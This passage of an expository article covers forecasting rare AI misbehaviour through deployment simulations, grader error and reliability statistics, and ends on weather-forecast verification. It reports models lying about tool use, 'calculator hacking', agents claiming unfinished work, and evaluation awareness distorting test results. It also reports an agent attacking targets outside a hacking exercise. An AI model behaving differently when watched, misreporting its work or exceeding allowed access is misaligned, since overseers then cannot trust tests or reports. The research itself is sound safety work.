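The simulation did well at predicting whether a kind of misbehaviour would become more or less common. Among the disallowed-content categories, 13 rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of these cases, while the challenging prompts did so in seven.

Only four of the 13 cases were blind forecasts for GPT-5.4, though the simulation was right in all four. Three of the six misses for the challenging prompts were ties, because no model produced any extremist content on those prompts. Some of the simulation's successes also depended on very few replies. For example, it correctly predicted a rise in extremist content with GPT-5.4 because the simulated rate went from 0.8 to 1.3 per 100,000, a difference of about one reply in a sample of 200,000. With small changes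 included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the challenging prompts in 16.

Across all 60 forecasts for three models, the correlation between predicted and actual rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Anyone who knows roughly which kinds of misbehaviour are common will get a high correlation, because the rates differ so widely. The grader flagged GPT-5.4 for fabricated facts in 322 of every 100,000 replies and for extremism in about five. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for "no change", and both had a median error of about 1.5-fold. The correlation would also be the same if every forecast were too high by the same factor.

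The registered comparison between the simulation and "no change" used the log score, which does penalise bias. For each category, the team calculated the difference between the two scores. They then reversed the signs of these differences in every possible combination, about a million in all. Of these combinations, 66% favoured the simulation at least as much as the real result did, so there was no evidence that the simulation was better.

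These are some of the rates behind that result, per 100,000 replies:

| Behaviour | "No change" (GPT-5.2's rate) | Simulation | GPT-5.4's actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

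In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched for something. The simulation's forecast for this behaviour was 21 times too low, its largest error. The "no change" forecast was about three times too low.

We can convert these scores into a skill score, where 0 means no better than "no change" and 1 means a perfect forecast of every rate. The simulation's skill over the 20 categories is about −0.4, or about +0.2 if the fabricated facts category is excluded. With so few categories and so much depending on one of them, the test could easily have missed a real advantage, but a developer could not have relied on the simulation to improve on last year's figures.

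Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation did better where it mattered most, in the categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. It was closer than "no change" in eight of those 11 categories and in three of the other nine. But this grouping depends on the outcome, and "no change" is bound to do badly on categories that changed. Before release, a developer knows only where the simulation predicts a large change. By the published rates, its forecast differed from the old rate by a factor of at least 1.5 in eight categories, and it was closer to the outcome than "no change" in only four of them.

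The challenging prompts are a weaker baseline than "no change", which beat them by almost as much as the simulation did on the nine categories that all three methods cover. Comparing against them is still useful because developers have relied on such prompts when deciding whether to release a model. The prompts are poor at predicting how often a model will misbehave, though they may be good for finding weaknesses.

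### Changed users or an unfaithful simulation

A forecast of this kind can be wrong because people use the new model differently, or because the simulation doesn't reproduce the conditions in which the model really runs. Once GPT-5.4 was in use, Williams and colleagues could separate the two by simulating it again on its own conversations:

forecast / actual rate = (A / B) × (B / C)

The forecast, A, is the simulated rate on GPT-5.2's conversations. B is the simulated rate on GPT-5.4's conversations, and C is the actual rate. A and B differ only in the conversations, so A/B measures the effect of changed use. B and C come from the same period of use, so B/C measures environment fidelity, or how closely the simulation matches real conditions. If A is 12, B is 10 and C is 20, changed use raises the forecast by 20% and the simulation's inaccuracy halves it, so the forecast is 40% too low overall.

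The largest errors came mainly from the simulation. With a perfectly simulated environment, the worst error would have been about 2.5-fold instead of 21-fold. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that they generated replies with different software from what ChatGPT runs on. They have since fixed this. Tools are harder to simulate, because a search or a file may no longer give the result it gave in the original conversation. Calculator hacking misuses the browser tool, so it may be especially sensitive to such differences.

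Changes in how people used the models probably mattered less because the two models were similar and only a few months apart. Williams and colleagues warn against assuming the same for a model with very different abilities or tools, which people might use for new purposes. Even for a single model, misbehaviour rates varied from week to week, typically by more than they changed from one model to the next. Some of that variation came from OpenAI's adjustments, such as new standing instructions to the model, but the variation still suggests that forecasts should use the most recent conversations available.

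A developer can estimate the simulation's bias before release by simulating the current model and comparing the result with its known rate. For harassment, the simulated rate fell by 3%, from 37.6 for GPT-5.2 to 36.5 for GPT-5.4, and both figures were well below the actual rates. Applying that 3% fall to GPT-5.2's actual rate of 56.0 gives a forecast of 54.4 for GPT-5.4. The actual rate was 63.4, so the adjusted forecast was much closer than the simulated 36.5. Over the nine categories with the necessary figures, this adjustment would have raised the skill relative to "no change" from about 0.1 to about 0.5. Nobody registered the adjustment in advance, so it needs testing on another model.

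OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a safety report published with that model, compares one simulation with another for this reason. It predicts about the same amount of disallowed content overall as for GPT-5.5, but 40% more sexual content and about 40% fewer bad responses on mental health. When OpenAI simulated GPT-5.5 on its own conversations, the median error was only 1.2-fold. However, the company had changed its simulation too much to fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5, and building a record of forecasts requires keeping the method the same long enough to score them.

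### Public conversations and simulated tools

Outside researchers don't have OpenAI's private conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated the forecasts with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024 whose users agreed to share their chats. The average error was 2.44-fold, compared with 1.75-fold for recent private data. In 64% of comparisons, the WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more, where guessing would give 50%. Outsiders also usually can't see a model's written reasoning. When the grader couldn't see it, the average error for dishonesty and similar behaviour rose from 2.5-fold to 3.1-fold, though this difference could be due to chance.

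*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the comparison to five models. The correlation between predicted and actual rates was 0.65 on a logarithmic scale, and 95% of predictions were within a factor of about 11. Errors were about 37 times larger in the six categories most relevant to agents (models that use tools to carry out tasks). This is unsurprising, since about two-thirds of the WildChat conversations had at most two messages from the user, and 3% consisted of a single greeting. WildChat can help show which ordinary failures are common, but not how often a coding agent will claim to have finished work it hasn't done.

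Agents are also difficult to simulate with private data. One task can involve hundreds of commands, and an untested model with access to live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues had another language model simulate the response to each command. They used about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to the company's coding agent, Codex. To make the responses realistic, they gave the simulator the original conversation, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past commands and responses, and read-only access to network services.

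They then showed a language model one real and one simulated continuation and asked which was real. It chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time without these aids and 49.5% with them; 50% would mean it could not tell real from simulated. The team had tuned the simulator's instructions against this judge over eight rounds, so a different judge might have done better. In a more direct test, simulating GPT-5.4 on its own tasks gave misbehaviour rates similar to the real ones. The paper also forecasts rates for GPT-5.5 as an agent, but has no outcomes to compare them with.

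### When the test changes the behaviour

A test can cause a distribution shift, because a model may behave differently when its input looks like a test. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that its input looks like a test. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) report in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that evaluation awareness has already affected the results of some alignment tests, which check for behaviour such as deception or sabotage.

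Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of conversations that it takes to be real and 0.1% of those that it takes to be tests. If it recognises 99% of tests, its measured rate is

0.99 × 0.1% + 0.01 × 1% = 0.109%

If it mistakes 5% of real conversations for tests, its rate in use is

0.05 × 0.1% + 0.95 × 1% = 0.955%

The test result is almost nine times too low, and more test prompts of the same kind would not correct it.

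Williams and colleagues measured GPT-5.2's awareness of being tested in three ways. They gave whole conversations to a separate copy of the model and asked it whether each one was a test. They also searched the original model's written reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test and, separately, for any discussion of how someone might grade or monitor it.

| Source of the conversations | Identified as a test when asked | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Reasoning about grading or monitoring |
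|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulated use | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.08% |
| Alignment tests | almost 100% | 1.2–26.8% | 62–76% |
| Capability tests | 98.9–100% | 0% | 0.8–29% |

The separate copy mostly relied on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions. Its near-perfect detection doesn't prove that the original model noticed the same cues while working, or that it acted on them. Still, the simulation removed most of the signs of a test. This was a favourable case, because GPT-5.2 was continuing its own conversations. A new model continues an older model's conversations, and might recognise that the earlier replies are not its own.

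Later results for agents are less reassuring. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation of 54,218 internal Codex tasks. GPT-6 Astra showed evaluation awareness in its reasoning in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 0.76% in the original tasks. The original tasks came from a mix of models, so it is unclear how much of the difference the simulation caused. A judge mistook Astra's simulated work for the real work 42.6% of the time, so the simulated work was somewhat easier to spot than in the earlier experiment.

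In the same simulation, a monitoring system flagged serious misbehaviour, such as deleting data without permission, in 34 of Astra's tasks and 73 of Sol's. Astra still had about 57% fewer flags when tasks in which either model's reasoning showed awareness were excluded. This makes awareness a less likely explanation for the improvement, but does not rule out awareness that never appears in the written reasoning. OpenAI also reports that Astra's reasoning is less informative to monitors than Sol's was.

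Apollo Research, an outside group that tested Astra for deception, found that the model mentioned being tested in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how long it reasoned. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence about the model either way.

A test could also overstate how often a model misbehaves if the model acts recklessly because it believes nothing in the test is real. The UK government's AI Security Institute gave Astra simulated hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the rules did not mention internet access, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs. Astra often raised the possibility in its reasoning that it was in a simulation, but the institute could not determine how much that influenced the attacks.

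### Errors by the grader

Every rate in these studies is the share of replies that a grader flagged, which can be very different from the share that were really bad. Two figures describe a grader's accuracy. Sensitivity is the share of bad replies that it flags, and specificity is the share of acceptable replies that it leaves alone. If the true rate is r, the grader flags

f = sensitivity × r + (1 − specificity) × (1 − r)

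Suppose 10 of every 100,000 replies are bad, and a grader has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99.9%. It flags nine of the ten bad replies and 0.1% of the 99,990 acceptable ones, or about 100. Only nine of the roughly 109 flagged replies are bad, and the measured rate is about 11 times the true rate.

Such a grader would also hide real changes. If the next model misbehaved twice as often, producing 20 bad replies per 100,000, the number of flags would rise by only 8%, from 109 to 118, and a forecast of "no change" would look excellent. Using the same grader before and after release does not solve this. Its false alarms appear in both the forecast and the outcome, so close agreement between the two shows only that the developer can predict what the grader will flag.

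OpenAI's graders must be more specific than this for the rarest categories. If a grader flags only 4.6 replies in 100,000 for extremism, its false alarms can't be more common than that. But most or all of those flags could be false, and the *GPT-5.6 System Card* cautions that OpenAI's labels may be imprecise for rare behaviour. GPT-5.5's score on a hate test fell because of requests to translate hateful text, which OpenAI's rules allow. In the system that monitors Codex, the highest severity level is for actions that are part of a broader harmful plan. By September 2026, every flag at that level had been a false alarm, apart from synthetic checks of the monitor.

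If testers know the grader's accuracy, they can solve the equation for the true rate, as in the earlier flu example:

r = (f − (1 − specificity)) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With 109 flags per 100,000, this gives the true rate of 10. But the result depends heavily on the specificity. If the specificity were really 99.92%, the grader would flag about 89 replies, and a tester who still assumed 99.9% would get a rate of −12 per 100,000. Measuring specificity precisely enough takes a lot of data. In a check on 100,000 acceptable replies, the expected 100 false alarms would vary by about 10 through chance alone, which is as large as the rate the tester wants to measure.

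It is usually easier for people to review the flagged replies. In the example, they would read 109 replies, find the nine bad ones, and divide nine by the grader's sensitivity of 90% to estimate a total of 10 bad replies. They would still need to know the sensitivity, which is hard to measure on real conversations because the one bad reply the grader missed is among the 99,891 it did not flag.

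## How much testing does a claim of rare failure need?

A language model may still produce harmful replies even if reviewers check 100,000 of its replies and find no harmful ones, because a sample of that size can easily miss a rare failure. Engineers who certify aircraft and nuclear plants have faced this problem for decades.

### The rule of three

If each trial fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which a clean record has only a 5% chance:

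(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so taking logarithms gives

p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, if a model completes n independent trials without failing, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. After 100,000 such trials, the bound is 3 in 100,000. After a million, it is 3 in a million, so a model used a billion times could still fail about 3,000 times. At 99% confidence, the bound is about 4.6/n. If one trial fails, the 95% bound rises to about 4.7/n.

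A model must be much safer than the limit to have a good chance of passing such a test. Supporting a limit of one failure in a million trials takes three million trials without a failure. A model whose true failure rate is exactly one in a million has a 5% chance of passing, and a model ten times safer has a 74% chance.

*Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2016) lists the conditions that the international standard IEC 61508 sets for this kind of calculation. The tests must have the same mix of cases as real use, they must be independent (so clustered cases count for less), and the tester must detect every failure. A grader that catches only 90% of failures raises the bound to about 3.3/n. At Britain's Sizewell B nuclear power station, engineers ran 5,000 simulated emergencies to support a limit of one failure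 in 1,000 for the reactor's shutdown software. If all 5,000 succeed, the 99% confidence bound is 0.92 in 1,000.

The same arithmetic explains why OpenAI's deployment simulation loses resolution for very rare events, as *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) notes. A sample of 200,000 replies with no failures is still consistent with a failure rate of 15 per million.

### When use differs from the tests

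The rule of three can be extended to some distribution shifts. Sort the cases into kinds, and let tᵢ be the share of tests that are of kind i, uᵢ the share of real use, and qᵢ the chance that the model fails on a case of that kind. If no kind is more than k times as common in use as in testing, then uᵢ ≤ k tᵢ for every kind, and

failure rate in use = Σ uᵢqᵢ ≤ k Σ tᵢqᵢ = k × failure rate in testing

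The bound after n clean trials therefore grows at most k-fold, to 3k/n. If k is 10, a million clean trials give a bound at least as tight as 100,000 clean trials with the right mix would.

This result requires qᵢ to stay the same, so it does not cover concept shift. The kinds also have to be narrow enough. If "medical questions" is a single kind, a change from questions about colds to questions about overdoses may raise its failure rate without changing its share.

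Bishop and Povyakalo give an example with 3,000 tests, none of which failed, covering five kinds of emergency. One kind is rare and gets only six tests, or 0.2% of the total. If it makes up 10.2% of emergencies in use, k is 51, and the 95% bound rises from 0.1% to 5.1%. An exact calculation gives 4.0%, because six tests without a failure still allow a failure rate of up to 39% on that kind, which makes up 10.2% of emergencies. Adding 300 tests of the rare kind reduces the bound to 0.22%. Adding 300 tests of every kind, which is 50% more testing, keeps the bound at 0.1% even if any one kind's share of emergencies rises by ten percentage points.

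When a kind of case is missing from the tests altogether, no value of k is large enough. The model might fail on every such case, so the whole share has to be added to the bound:

| Clean trials | Same mix in use | Some kinds up to 10 times as common in use | 1% of use unlike anything tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3% | 1.3% |
| 1 million | 3 per million | 30 per million | 1.0003% |
| 1 billion | 3 per billion | 30 per billion | 1.0000003% |

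In the last column, further testing makes almost no difference. Even with many more tests, the results alone cannot exclude a failure rate near 1%, which is ten million failures in a billion uses. OpenAI's simulation, for example, left out conversations with attached files. If those were 5% of use, no number of clean replies in other conversations could by itself exclude an overall failure rate of 5%.

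A model is unlikely to fail on every unfamiliar case, but the existing tests can't show this. Developers can get evidence by testing the missing cases or, for some software, by proving that part of the input range is safe. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (Ray and Thakkar, 2026) combines proof with sampling for ordinary programs. In its example, a fault can occur only for inputs of 50 or more, which make up 0.57% of use. A single automated proof covers the other 99.43%, so all the tests can be run on the remainder. If a proof covers all but a share w of use, and n tests of the remainder find no failures, the upper bound on the overall failure rate is 3w/n. With 10,000 tests, the bound in this example is 1.7 failures per million, compared with 300 per million without the proof. Existing proof methods for neural networks handle only small networks and small changes to known inputs, so this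 approach cannot yet help much with language models.

### Limits of life testing

Even without any distribution shift, some safety requirements are too strict to test. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a flight-control system that may fail on no more than one ten-hour flight in a billion. A system that just meets this limit fails about once in ten billion hours. Engineers running one copy would wait 1.14 million years on average to see a failure, and with 10,000 copies they would still wait 114 years.

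Engineers had hoped to avoid the wait by fixing faults as they appeared and extrapolating the improvement. Butler and Finelli applied this idea to data from an earlier experiment. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet the flight requirement after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years.

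Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain why fixing faults improves reliability more slowly as testing continues. Testers tend to find the most frequent faults first, so each later fault takes longer to find and removing it brings less improvement. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A fix can also introduce a new fault, and engineers need another long period without failure to be confident that it hasn't.

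Littlewood and Strigini also worked out what a clean record implies about the future. If an assessor starts with no opinion about the failure rate and then sees t hours without a failure, the chance of a further s hours without one is

t / (t + s)

After 1,000 hours of testing without a failure, the system has an even chance of running another 1,000 hours without one, but only about a 0.1% chance of running a million. To have an even chance of running a billion hours without a failure, it would need a billion failure-free hours of testing.

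*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) makes a similar calculation for self-driving cars. Human drivers in the United States had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would require data from about 8.8 billion miles, including about 96 deaths, which would take the same fleet 400 years.

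A contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list discussion among safety engineers, asked why the fleet should have only 100 cars. A fleet of 100,000 cars, each driven for an hour a day on 250 days a year, would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. This is a fair objection to the 400-year estimate, but the cars in a fleet that large would probably already be on sale. The evidence would then come after the release decision, and the public would bear the risk in the meantime.

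Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for systems that receive inputs slowly in use but that engineers can test quickly. A system that receives one input a day in use, tested at ten inputs a second, could meet their flight requirement after about 1.3 years of testing. A daily flood model doesn't qualify, because engineers get only one river outcome a day to check its forecasts against, even if it can produce a million forecasts quickly.

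Many copies of a language model can answer test prompts at once, but a person or another system still has to judge the answers. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, observed that faster computers had made very large simulated tests feasible, and that doubts about the test equipment and the method of recognising failures had therefore become more important. They also said that some readers had wrongly credited them with a fixed limit on what testing can show, such as one failure in 10,000. In their view, the limit depends on the system, the evidence available and the money to collect it.

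### Combining tests with earlier evidence

The calculation that gives 275 million miles uses no evidence about the car from before it goes on the road. In practice, engineers have such evidence from simulations, design checks and similar products. Bayesian statistics can express it as a prior, a probability distribution over possible failure rates, and update the prior with the test results. However, engineers can rarely justify a complete distribution, and when tests produce few failures, arbitrary details of the prior can determine the conclusion.

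Conservative Bayesian inference requires only one or two beliefs that the assessor can defend. It considers every prior consistent with those beliefs and uses the one that gives the least favourable conclusion. In the version by Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, the assessor has confidence θ that the failure rate is no higher than an engineering goal ε. After n clean miles, the confidence that the rate is within a looser limit p is at least

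θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

This is the result for a prior that puts probability θ exactly at the goal and the rest just above the limit, where an unsafe car is hardest to tell from a safe one.

Zhao and colleagues set the limit at the human death rate and the goal at a rate 100 times lower. An assessor who starts out 90% confident that the car meets the goal needs 69 million clean miles, a quarter of Kalra and Paddock's figure, to be 95% confident that it is as safe as a human driver. An assessor who starts out only 10% confident needs 476 million. No number of clean miles can support a limit stricter than the goal, because the assessor stated no belief about rates that low.

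The saving in the first case depends largely on evidence collected before the road test, because the 69 million miles raised the assessor's confidence only from 90% to 95%. That earlier evidence has to be strong, and a good track record may not be enough. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a company's development method has succeeded in all of n projects, an assessor with no other information should give the next project a (n + 1)/(n + 2) chance of succeeding. That is 92% after ten successes, assuming the new product resembles the old ones. Zhao and colleagues suggest relying on simple safety devices that contain no machine learning, such as one that stops the car, because engineers can verify these by established methods.

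The method also shows how much extra testing doubt about new conditions can require. Suppose the car has driven 69 million miles without a death in one city, and the company wants to make the same claim in another. If the assessor is certain that the car is at least as safe in the second city, the company needs no further test miles. If the assessor is 99% confident of this, the company needs about 19 million more miles without a death, and at 80% it needs about 170 million. That is more than the first city required, because the assessor's belief about the engineering goal applied only to the first city. The least favourable prior also includes the possibility that the car is almost perfect in the first city and unsafe in the second, and a clean record in the first city is no evidence against this.

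The level of detail in failure records matters as well. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) studies a monitor that can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a danger. If its log shows how many failures occurred but not which type each one was, an assessment can be dangerously optimistic even when the assessor tries to use the log cautiously.

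Conservative inference can also guide the release of a system in stages. *Bootstrapping confidence* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2021) proposes this for autonomous vehicles. The operator limits early use to what the present evidence can support, then extends it as safe operation adds more evidence. This fits Littlewood and Strigini's result, because a record without failures is much stronger evidence about the next period of similar length than about one a thousand times as long.

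### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

Counting failures treats all clean replies alike, even though some queries are much more likely than others to produce a bad one. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, instead measured each query's elicitation probability, the chance that it makes the model show a particular behaviour. They used the highest of these probabilities in a small test to forecast the highest in a much larger set of queries.

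The method relies on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima and other rare values. It first converts each elicitation probability p into a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

For many distributions, the share of queries S(ψ) with a score above ψ then follows a straight line on a logarithmic scale when ψ is high:

ln S(ψ) = aψ + b

Jones and colleagues fitted a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. Setting S(ψ) to 1/n gives the score that one query in n exceeds, which they convert back to a probability:

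ψ(n) = −(ln n + b)/a,  Q(n) = exp(−exp(−ψ(n)))

The slope a is negative, so Q(n) rises with n, and −ln Q(n) shrinks by the same factor each time n grows tenfold. Suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability above one in a million, and one in 1,000 has a probability above one in 10,000. Then −ln Q falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If the pattern continues, it will be 6.1 for one query in 10,000 and 4.1 for one in 100,000, which correspond to probabilities of 0.2% and 1.7%. A behaviour that a test of 1,000 queries would probably miss could therefore become fairly easy to trigger with the riskiest of 100,000 queries.

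In the main experiments, the queries were requests to Claude models from 2024, and the base models behind them, for help with dangerous substances. Jones and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or about 50-fold, so some forecasts must have been very far off. When 900 queries were used to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, the forecasts were within a factor of ten 86% of the time. Errors were much smaller for multiple-choice questions about behaviour such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown.

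Forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. A safety claim needs an upper bound that is rarely too low, and the method does not yet provide one. Most of the experiments measured the probability of one exact harmful reply, which is quick to compute, instead of the probability of any harmful reply. A smaller experiment that sampled many replies to each query also gave fairly accurate forecasts.

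The largest extrapolation covered three orders of magnitude. Jones and colleagues expect the method to work for larger deployments, but checking this would require generating millions or billions of queries. They also assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, and they did not test what happens when this is false. It may well be false for misuse, because people who fail to get harmful help can change their approach.

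### Sampling where failures are likely

Testers can also learn more from each test by choosing cases where failures are more common, as long as they correct for the choice afterwards. In stratified sampling, they test each kind of case separately, measure its failure rate rᵢ, and weight it by its share of real use:

overall rate = Σ uᵢrᵢ

*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) describes reweighting of this kind, which matches test results to a model of the conditions of use.

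Suppose 1% of conversations are about a risky topic on which a language model fails once in 1,000 conversations, and it never fails on anything else. The overall rate is 10 failures per million conversations. About 1,000 of 100,000 random conversations would be on the risky topic, and the tester would expect only one failure. If half of the 100,000 tests were on the risky topic, the tester would expect 50 failures and could estimate the rate much more precisely.

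However, concentrating tests on a known risk weakens the evidence about unknown ones. The tester does not know whether the model also fails on the other topics. After 50,000 clean tests on them, the rule of three still allows a failure rate of about 60 per million, six times the rate on record. Random sampling would have provided 99,000 such tests and lowered that limit to about 30 per million.

Importance sampling applies the same idea to individual replies. The tester draws replies from a proposal distribution, such as a version of the model altered to misbehave more often. Each bad reply then counts in proportion to how much more or less likely the original model was to produce it:

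estimated rate = (1/N) Σ f(x) × p(x)/q(x)

Here N is the number of replies, f(x) is 1 for a bad reply and 0 otherwise, p(x) is the reply's probability under the original model, and q(x) is its probability under the altered one. Suppose the original model gives a certain bad reply once in 100,000 attempts and the altered model gives it once in ten. Each occurrence has a weight of 1/10,000. In 1,000 samples from the altered model, the tester would see the reply about 100 times and estimate its original rate at about one in 100,000, whereas 1,000 samples from the original model would probably contain none.

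The estimate can be wrong if the altered model hardly ever produces some other kind of failure. Suppose the original model also gives a different bad reply once in 100,000 attempts, but the altered model gives it only once in ten million. A sample of 1,000 will almost certainly miss that reply, and the estimate will be half the true rate. If the reply appears once, its weight of 100 raises the estimate to 10%, about 5,000 times too high. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls this problem under-coverage.

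Researchers tested several of these methods on language models in 2026. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), 1,000 importance samples gave about the same estimate as 10,000 ordinary samples for most of the harmful requests tested. But 10,000 ordinary samples cannot accurately measure a rate far below one in 10,000, so the comparison does not show how well the method works for failures that rare.

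*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) covers probabilities from one in 100,000 to one in a billion. It reports that importance sampling over prompts often found no prompt that triggered the rarest outputs, so the estimate was zero. A developer could mistake that zero for evidence of safety. The paper instead breaks a rare event into a series of more common steps. If a model must pass six stages to fail, and one in ten of the cases that reach each stage passes it, the probability of failure is one in a million, but the tester can measure each stage with a moderate number of samples.

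*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a related method that samples only from the original model, so it doesn't depend on finding a good proposal distribution. While the model is writing, the method shifts sampling towards unfinished replies that seem more likely to end in failure, based on values inside the network. In tests on small and large models, it was more efficient and reliable than ordinary sampling. It may still undersample a kind of failure whose early signs it doesn't detect.

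## What can be borrowed from weather forecasting and medicine?

Weather forecasters and doctors depend on predictive models that can go wrong when conditions change, and both professions have routines for testing those models in use. The weather routine is stricter, and it has recently had to cover AI models that learn from past weather instead of solving the equations of physics.

### Keeping score of the weather

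The US National Hurricane Center publishes its forecasts before a storm arrives and archives them, along with those of the computer models its staff consult. After the storm, analysts reconstruct its "best track" from all the observations. The track error is the distance between the storm's forecast position and its best-track position for the same time.

Fixed rules determine which forecasts count. The National Hurricane Center scores a forecast only if the storm was a tropical or subtropical cyclone both when the forecast was made and at the time being forecast. This leaves out some mistakes, such as predicting a strong hurricane for Friday when the storm dies out on Thursday. But the rule is the same for everyone, and models are compared only on cases that all of them forecast.

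Every forecast is also compared with one from a simple statistical model that uses only climatology and persistence. The model's errors show how hard each season was to predict. Relative to this model, 2025 was one of the National Hurricane Center's most skilful years for forecasting storm strength, even though the centre's errors were higher than in the previous couple of years. The centre's *NHC Verification Report 2025 Preview* explains that the simple model's results showed the storms to be about 50% harder to predict than average. For example, if the simple model's average error rises from 20 to 30 knots and the centre's rises from 12 to 14, the centre's skill, meaning its percentage improvement over the model, rises from 40% to 53%.

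National weather services also compare their global models with each other. In 2011 the World Meteorological Organization made the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) responsible for collecting and publishing a standard set of scores, as ECMWF's *WMO Lead Centre for Deterministic Forecast Verification* describes. ECMWF (2011) presented rules that specify a common grid, climatology and interpolation method, so that no service can gain by choosing its own. ECMWF also publishes results that are unfavourable to its own model. Its 2025 evaluation reported that it still led overall for conditions higher in the atmosphere, but that other centres had partly overtaken it for weather near the ground.

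### Three ways for a forecast to be good

A forecast can have a low error without being useful. *What is a good forecast?* (Murphy, 1993) distinguishes three ways a forecast can be good, which people tend to confuse. Consistency is how closely a forecast matches the forecaster's own best judgement. Quality is how closely forecasts match what happens. Value is the benefit people get from using the forecasts to make decisions.

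Proper scores reward consistency, but outsiders can rarely observe it because they see only the published forecast, not the forecaster's judgement. Brooks and Doswell (1996), who applied Murphy's scheme to a set of forecasts, said they could not assess consistency. For a language model, it is unclear what would count as the judgement. OpenAI's gpt-oss models, for example, had relatively well-calibrated stated confidence but poorly calibrated token probabilities.

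Hurricane forecasters sometimes give up a little quality for value. Computer models can shift a predicted track back and forth every few hours, and it is hard to organise an evacuation around a forecast that keeps moving. The National Hurricane Center therefore adjusts its track gradually and accepts some loss of accuracy, according to *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (Local 10, 2026), by the hurricane specialist Michael Lowry. Forecasters call this steadiness "consistency" too, but it can reduce consistency in Murphy's sense, because a forecaster who thinks the track has moved 100 km and publishes a shift of 50 km is not reporting her best judgement.

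A forecast's value also depends on who uses it. Suppose protecting a building before a hurricane costs C, and leaving it unprotected would lead to a loss of L if damaging winds hit. If protection prevents the whole loss, the owner should act when the chance of damaging winds is above C/L. If C/L is 0.001, the owner should act on any chance above 0.1%. An ensemble of 50 forecasts is too small for this owner, because it can't give any probability between zero and 2%. If the true chance of damaging winds is 1%, there is a 60% probability that none of the 50 forecasts will include them. With 1,000 forecasts, at least one almost certainly will.

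In *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI*, Alet, Andersson and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in Google DeepMind's hurricane model. For users with a ratio of 0.001, 1,000 forecasts made seven days ahead were more valuable than 50 forecasts made five days ahead. Murphy also pointed out that a forecast with a better score on a single measure of quality isn't necessarily more valuable. Of the two invented flood models at the start, the one that always forecast 0.27% had the better Brier score but was worthless to anyone who needed a warning.

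### Cyclones removed from the training data

AI weather models are sequence models. They predict the state of the atmosphere a few hours ahead, then use that prediction as the input for the next step. Most are trained on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physical model.

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, tested whether such a model can forecast storms stronger than any it has trained on. They trained an AI model called FourCastNet on five versions of the ERA5 data for 1979 to 2015, with five copies for each version:

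| Training data | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
|---|---|
| Everything | Fairly good, though somewhat too weak |
| A random 25% removed, but no strong cyclones | About the same |
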